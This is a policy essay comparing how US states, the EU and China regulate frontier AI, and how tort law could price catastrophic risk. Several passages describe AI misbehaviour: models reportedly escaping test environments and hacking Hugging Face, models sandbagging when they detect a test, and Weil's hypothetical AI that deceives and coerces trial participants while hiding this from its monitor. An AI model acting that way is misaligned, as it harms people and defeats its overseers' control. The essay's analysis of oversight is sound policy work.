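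A court would probably give voluntary standards such as NIST's framework some weight, but ignoring one suggestion, such as having a plan to halt, would probably not be enough to make a company liable. NIST tells companies to apply its framework as best suits their needs, so a jury could still find the company careful. The plaintiff would also have to prove that a plan to halt would have prevented her injury. A company's own framework may be better evidence than NIST's, because a developer that has promised a particular safeguard can hardly argue later that it was impractical.

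This gives company lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. At the end of September 2026, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at a meeting with President Trump. It commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A plaintiff would struggle to show that a company had broken that promise. Kierans and colleagues, however, expect detailed documentation to help companies. They cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough governance records can significantly reduce a company's liability and improve its access to insurance. Both effects seem possible, because detailed records help a company that kept its promises and hurt one that didn't.

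Public officials can also punish a company for describing its safety work falsely. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly alleged that the company had made unfounded safety claims. California's SB 53, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its own framework. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

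SB 53 also penalises a company for failing to follow its framework, whatever the company has said about it. That provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, has no exception for good faith. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably misread its framework in February, its statements about compliance would probably be lawful, but it could still owe a penalty for releasing the model without the safeguards. The Attorney General would first have to convince a court that the framework required those safeguards, and ambiguous wording makes that harder.

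### The three state laws

California first considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as very light-touch.

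New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also became weaker before it was final. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing models they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the prohibition.

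Illinois followed with SB 315, which became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

All three laws use California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. They require a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework on the same ten topics. These include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

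| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Detail required | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How the company "approaches" each topic |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
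| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for that penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Developers that pass the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic information about each model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large developers, so these duties have much less force for a well-funded start-up with few sales.

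New York and Illinois will also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement works like a licence that a company can get without showing that its model is safe. New York's law comes closer to central regulation because it also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, paid for by the developers, that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements.

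The Illinois audit is the main addition to California's model. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that advocates had wanted audits in the two earlier laws, but the provision was dropped from both. In Illinois, the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

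None of the three laws lets private persons sue over a violation, except that California lets employees who work on safety risks sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws leave existing legal remedies intact, so an injured person could still sue for negligence and use the company's framework as evidence. It is less clear whether a judge would let her use a violation of the law to establish negligence per se.

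### What the laws leave to the company

None of the three laws limits how much risk a company may take. Suppose two developers each find a one in a thousand chance that their new model will help someone kill thousands of people. Both could comply fully with the laws even if one withheld its model because it judged the risk too high and the other released its model because its framework allows risks up to one in a hundred.

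A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. No one has to approve the justification. As written, the rule seems to let a developer relax a threshold, release a model under the new version and publish the change a few weeks later. An attentive reader might notice, because the company would still have to summarise its risk assessment when it releases the model.

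The Illinois audit will not fill this gap, because it checks compliance with the law's requirements, including whether the company follows its own framework. An auditor could confirm that the second developer had followed its one-in-a-hundred rule without judging whether the rule was sensible. Kierans and colleagues cite Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster as a warning, because formal compliance there coexisted with what researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Illinois does require the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, which could reveal some overlooking of this kind.

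The penalties are also small. The maximum for a single violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that could owe it. If a developer's framework promised the $10 million round of testing from the earlier example, skipping the tests would save ten times that penalty. The main pressure on that company to keep its promise would probably have to come from bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits.

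### Whether companies keep to their frameworks

In passing SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Kierans and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 review, add that many frontier developers did not appear to have a plan to halt, as NIST suggests they should. They acknowledge that some companies may have had unpublished plans.

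The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a more direct test because it concerns a specific promise and a specific release. But it is still an allegation against one company, and it depends partly on OpenAI's own judgment of what its model could do. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, considered the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can adopt any plan it chooses and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

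There is also some evidence of restraint. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of critical cyber risk. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. These steps must have had some commercial cost. But they came after two of its models had escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so they are weak evidence that a framework will stop a company before anything goes wrong. These episodes mostly involve one company and are too few to show how often developers keep their promises.

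California has begun to investigate but has not publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI accountability programme in February 2026, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. His office would not confirm or deny it was looking into the Midas Project's complaint. At the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), does not mention a charge under SB 53.

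Politico reported that the July attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Bonta may still be able to ask whether OpenAI followed its own commitments on internal use, because a framework must already cover those risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers that AI developers' products pose to consumers, according to Singh's Reuters report, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

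### Expertise, flexibility and competition

The main argument for self-regulation is that the party that knows most about a risk should choose the precautions, which is the first of Shavell's four conditions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies this argument to SB 53. Frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. The government can then check their claims and use the evidence to write better rules. One author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives reports under the law.

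Ziosi and colleagues also argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed legislation. Governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Frameworks are easier to revise. OpenAI could add a new test for autonomy next month, whereas California's Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations to legislators about changing the law's definition of a frontier model. But a company could also drop a test, and California's law relies much more on trust than on verification, since it does not require an outside audit. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that the state needs more capacity for evaluation.

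Competition is the most serious difficulty. A developer that delays its model by three months for more testing may lose many customers to a rival that doesn't, but will lose few if the rival delays too. Each therefore has a reason to go ahead, even if both would prefer a slower race. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and asked whether anyone believed Elon Musk's company xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. OpenAI's pause in August fits that view, since OpenAI was one of the leaders.

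A legal minimum for every company would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, which may be part of why OpenAI now asks for tougher rules. Another possible reason is that stricter requirements could, as one expert told Fortune (2026), protect OpenAI's head start by creating an obstacle for competitors.

SB 53 does little to relieve the competitive pressure, because it holds each company to its own promises. A developer with a strict framework can be penalized for a release that would be lawful for a rival with a looser one, which gives both a reason to promise less. Negligence law somewhat counters this incentive, since a court can find the looser framework itself unreasonable, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

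## How the European Union's central regulator works

The European Union also lets developers write their own safety frameworks, but the Commission's AI Office sees each framework and can test the model, demand changes or have the model withdrawn. The rules apply to every "provider", the AI Act's term for a company that develops a general-purpose model and offers it in the Union, wherever the company is based. Providers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on August 2, 2026.

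### How a model enters the system

A model comes under the rules if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes of any model above the 10²⁵ threshold, or if the Commission designates it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office.

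A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the duty can arise before the model exists. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. A company might argue this if inefficient training left its model far weaker than the leading models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if it fails to persuade the Commission, the model keeps its classification.

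If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate its model as a systemic-risk model. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but it must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current.

All providers of general-purpose models have some basic duties. Article 53 requires technical documentation and a copyright policy, and Article 54 requires companies from outside the Union to appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The provider must:

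- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including risks from the model's development
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Providers turn to the Code of Practice for details such as tests and limits on risk, which Article 55 does not specify.

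### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) consists of ten commitments. Suppose a company that has signed the Code is preparing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

The company needs a framework describing how it will assess and limit systemic risk. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. If the company uses all the time allowed, the office has a new framework for about a week before release.

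**Identifying risks.** The company compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decides which of them are systemic. Whatever it decides, it must also assess four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning that the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain
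- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence, meaning that the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning that the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

The first three resemble the items on California's list of catastrophic risks, but manipulation has no counterpart there. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One scenario for this model might describe a criminal gang using it to break into hospital networks.

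To analyse the risks, the company gathers outside information, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model. It then works out how each scenario could unfold and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. They must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests. The final estimate can be a percentage or a word such as "moderate".

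Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed, or the company looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Before deciding whether the risks are acceptable, the company must divide each specified risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For cyber offence, a lower tier might be a model that helps an expert find flaws faster, and a higher tier might be a model that breaks into well-defended networks unaided. At least one tier must be above what the current model can do. The company must explain which safeguards each tier requires and why they make the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

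The company may then continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. The American state laws contain no such rule. However, the Code doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so a company that tolerates a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster could still conclude that it may proceed, although it would have to justify that figure to the AI Office.

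To mitigate the risks, the hacking model's developer might train it to refuse certain requests, monitor what users ask it to do, and give vetted security researchers access first. These safeguards must hold up against people who try to get round them.

The company must also protect the model from theft. At a minimum, it must plan for insiders, including the model itself, and for hackers who do not work for a government. The Code describes such hackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. If the company expects other attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service, it must plan for them too. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one anyone can already download.

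**Reporting to the AI Office.** The company must send the office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report gives the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these samples to check whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test was badly designed. The company must also describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

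The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. If it has an interim version and considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late. Because a company can release a dangerous model before resolving any dispute with the regulator, the European system is not a licensing regime, although its critics sometimes treat it as one.

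After release, the company must monitor how people use the model, report serious incidents within days, and usually update the report on its most capable models every six months. It must also make specific people responsible for systemic risk. For example, the Code accepts a chief risk officer who does not also run research or products, which would separate judgments about risk from the desire to launch.

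### Who signed, and what refusal means

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025 and is still not on the list. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it either.

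A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 55, and has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta, for example, could submit its own framework and argue that it protects the public equally well. This gives the company more freedom, but also more paperwork and less certainty about what the Commission will accept.

Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the AI Act, and Samwald and colleagues write that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company is legally presumed to comply only if it meets a harmonised European standard, and only for the duties that the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, companies can use the Code as evidence of compliance.

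CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may also indicate which practices will shape expectations globally. If so, an American plaintiff could cite a precaution in the Code as evidence that a careful developer would have taken it.

### From a letter to a recall

The AI Office prefers to start with technical meetings. It was already holding these with providers before August 2026 and described them as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If the meetings are not enough, the Commission has increasingly severe formal powers.

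The regulator can begin by requesting information from a provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can demand the documents the provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A plaintiff in an American court would normally have to survive a motion to dismiss before getting comparable documents.

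The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do this to check compliance if the documents were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, even without a failed request for documents. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests and request access to the model, including its source code. An implementing regulation in force since August 10, 2026 sets out how providers must grant that access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

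According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can request a restriction or recall under a looser condition, "where necessary and appropriate". If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

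The Commission's power to order compliance under the AI Act oddly refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not to Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. If a provider neglected its testing but the AI Office had not yet found a serious danger, the Commission might have trouble ordering the provider to do the tests. The Commission could still fine the provider for breaking Article 55.

Fines can reach 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider's side and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. It must also take into account any commitments made under the Code, which presumably helps a signatory that kept them. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel,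 reduce or increase the fine. A provider can also be fined for ignoring an information request, refusing access to a model, or not carrying out a measure the Commission has requested.

These fines are much larger than the American ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million. A 2 percent chance of that fine amounts to an expected loss of $12 million, which is more than the $10 million round of tests from the earlier example. The real incentive is weaker, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate and would rarely impose the maximum for one omission.

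The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. The Commission's stronger powers are still largely untested, although in December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported plans for formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI.

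### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Just before these powers took effect, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its official name is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force on July 27, 2026. The amendment did not postpone the rules for frontier models, though news that Europe had "delayed the AI Act" could give that impression.

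The delay applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of the duties for these systems now start in 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Omnibus also prohibits some further uses of AI and makes it easier to process personal data to detect bias. The text published by the Future of Life Institute allows the Commission to limit some high-risk requirements where other product-safety law protects people at least as well. The Omnibus introduces new regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings for trying out AI, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

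The most important change for frontier developers is that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both. OpenAI's models and the ChatGPT service built on them therefore come under one supervisor. According to a European Parliament summary, there are exceptions, particularly for sectors that a specialised national authority already supervises. For the systems it supervises, the office also gains the powers of a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale are safe.

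The Omnibus did not change the central regulation of frontier models. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27 shows no amendments to the provisions on classification and notification (Articles 51 and 52), powers (Articles 91 to 93) or fines (Article 101). The threshold of 10²⁵ operations also remains.

### An old threshold and a small office

The threshold was reasonable when only a few models exceeded it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months.

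The threshold can also miss dangerous models. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given ability, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations may match what only the largest models could do before. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but only after someone notices it.

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, which it can do without new legislation. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. An internal note covered in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026, but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. That order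 of work is a little worrying, because a higher threshold would make the Commission depend more on those criteria to catch dangerous models that use less computing power.

A low threshold would matter less if the AI Office had plenty of staff. In 2025 the Code's chairs praised its technical experts but said there were too few of them, and that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow frontier developments. They wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. With 100 safety staff, the office could assign ten people to each company if it supervised 10 companies, but only one if it supervised 100.

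Money is part of the difficulty. The chairs compared the office with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. The institute has no regulation to enforce, but it pays technical staff far more than government usually does and recruits them actively, including on trips to California. The Commission says it has since built the structures and skills it needs for enforcement. The Omnibus promises the office adequate resources but also gives it more to do.

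### Companies still assess their own models

Even a well-staffed office would start with evidence the company produced. The company chooses the scenarios, sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also chooses the outside evaluators, though they must be financially independent of it. OpenAI could therefore judge its own model under the Code much as it did in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

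The AI Office can question a company's conclusions about its model. It would receive the company's test results and reasoning, and could ask for more samples or run its own evaluation. If OpenAI argued that its model lacked long-range autonomy, the office could ask the scientific panel whether the tests supported that claim. A company that expects such questions will probably prepare more carefully, even if the office asks them only occasionally.

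This partly answers Shavell's point that the party with the most knowledge should choose the precautions, because the company still makes the first choice and the regulator gets enough information to challenge it. But the arrangement works only if officials can recognise a weak argument, and they may have only a few dozen pages from which to judge months of work by a large research team. They can then end up checking whether the report has every section, as the Illinois auditors might, rather than whether the model is safe.

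### Models still in development

Articles 2(8) and 3(63) of the Act exempt research and prototyping before a model goes on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Yet Article 55 refers to risks from "the development" of a model, and the Code commits signatories to assess risks throughout development. One way to reconcile these provisions is to read them as requiring a provider to look back at a model's development once it intends to sell the model, and as leaving models it never intends to sell outside the Act.

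The exemption became important after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests in 2026. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

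If the official is right, the Commission could not enforce containment rules while a company was testing a model. It could act only after containment had failed, which is too late for this risk. Like a court, it would be acting ex post, although it would not need a victim to sue.

The Act covers some internal use of a model even if the model never escapes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the rules can cover a model used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A company that runs its customer service on an unreleased model might therefore have duties under the Act. A company that uses the same model only to help design the next one probably has a better claim to the exemption, although that use may be more dangerous.

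### Pressure from Washington

Most of the frontier AI companies that the AI Office supervises are American. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg reported that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension with the United States. Recalling a leading American model would therefore be a matter of trade policy as well as safety, and the Commission might hesitate even if the technical case were good.

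It is hard to tell how much this pressure has affected enforcement so far. The AI Office may prefer dialogue out of diplomatic caution, but new regulators often begin that way, and the office may need time to learn. The EU had a convenient opportunity to weaken the frontier rules in the Omnibus and did not take it.

American law could also limit what the AI Office sees. The Code allows companies to redact their Model Reports where national security laws require it. If the United States classified the results of testing a model for nuclear or biological weapons risks, an American developer could lawfully withhold those results from the office, which might then know least about one of the most serious risks on its list.

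### China's version of central control

China also regulates AI centrally, but mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. In practice, providers must complete this filing before a public launch, so the Chinese system is closer to licensing than the European one is.

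State standards explain what the assessment involves. A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and the violation of trade secrets. To pass, a model must give acceptable answers in at least 90 percent of sampled cases and refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since built on this document.

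The pass marks are more definite than anything in the European Code, but they do not measure most frontier risks. A model could avoid every forbidden political topic and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, does discuss loss of control and misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance that companies do not need to satisfy before a launch.

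The Interim Measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train and test a dangerous model internally without the assessment that a much weaker public chatbot would need.

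## Harms larger than a company can pay for

Suppose a new model has a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $2 billion, so a precaution that removed the danger would be worth up to $2 billion to society. If the developer owns $20 billion, no court can collect more than that, so its expected liability is 0.2 percent of $20 billion, or $40 million. If it cares only about money, it will spend no more than $40 million on the precaution, even if it is certain that the victims would sue and win.

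Raising the damages does not solve this judgment-proof problem, because a company that cannot pay $1 trillion cannot pay $3 trillion either.

The leading developers are now richer than the company in this example. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to the stock-market filing quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A 0.2 percent chance of losing all of that is an expected loss of about $263 million, still only 13 percent of the $2 billion. Shareholders would also lose the business itself. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put its expected value above $1 trillion.

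The fear of losing Anthropic's value should make its owners more careful than if they could lose only its cash. But most of that value depends on future sales, which a catastrophe would probably destroy, so victims could not collect it. Victims might also have to share the cash with other creditors, since Anthropic has committed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. The judgment-proof problem is worse for smaller developers, which may soon be able to build models as dangerous as today's best.

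### Incentives near bankruptcy

Once a possible harm exceeds everything a company owns, a larger harm would cost the company no more. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release.

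Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better here, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing and can survive the disaster. In his second example, a company with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. For each programme, the table shows the total cost to society (the programme's cost plus expected harm) and to the company (the programme's cost plus expected damages).

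| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for society | Company's total under strict liability | Company's total under negligence, if "advanced" is reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
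| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability the company chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be about $1.6 billion better for society. Under negligence it moves up to the advanced programme if it expects a court to accept that as reasonable care.

However, Hand's inequality requires more than the advanced programme. Going from advanced to comprehensive costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so a court applying the inequality correctly would find the advanced programme negligent. The company would then go back to the basic one, because it never has more than $100 million at stake (2 percent of its $5 billion) and won't spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme to protect that. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt either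 of the stricter programmes, but on these figures the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one, and only if the court requires less care than Hand's inequality does.

Real juries are less predictable than this, so a company might reasonably hope that each extra precaution improves its chances at trial. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence gives a company's lawyers an argument for good testing that they would lack under strict liability. He still considers the problem severe under both rules.

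A company that has already caused a disaster may become more reckless. Suppose a developer with $20 billion has caused $60 billion of harm and expects to lose the lawsuit in three years. If it behaves carefully until then, its owners end up with nothing. If it rushes out a new model that has a one-in-five chance of earning $100 billion, they have the same chance of paying the damages and keeping $60 billion. A second disaster would cost them nothing extra, because they were going to lose the company anyway.

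Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and worries that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster towards superhuman AI. A negligence rule weakens the temptation somewhat, because the company might still win its case and reckless behaviour in the meantime would look bad to the jury. The prospect of a government rescue may not remove the temptation, because executives could still expect to lose much of their money and standing if the company failed.

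### Punitive damages for near misses

In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills one million people and acknowledges that ordinary damages cannot control a risk of that size. He proposes collecting the money earlier, from companies whose systems cause a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from a weaker but more trusted AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.

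The court also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2 percent risk of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is again $2 billion. The court divides this amount among 100 plaintiffs, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A company with $20 billion can pay the total of $2.01 billion, so it has a reason to worry about the catastrophe before releasing the system.

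Each plaintiff would receive $200 in punitive damages for every dollar of loss, which creates a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned a punitive award that was 145 times the compensatory damages, and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. At nine to one, Weil's plaintiffs could receive a total of $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5 percent of the $2 billion.

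Weil points out that some precedents support higher multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. If a court compared the punitive award Weil proposes with the expected catastrophe, the ratio would be one to one.

But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. It explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly everyone hurt by the catastrophe Weil has in mind would be outside the lawsuit. This looks like the most serious legal obstacle to his proposal, because a legislature cannot remove a constitutional limit. A penalty paid to the state might avoid this limit, but a public official would have to enforce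 the penalty, which is closer to regulation.

Legislators could remove the other legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove against most developers. Courts have also never based them on harm that did not happen, according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He thinks state courts have the power to change both rules, but considers legislation more likely.

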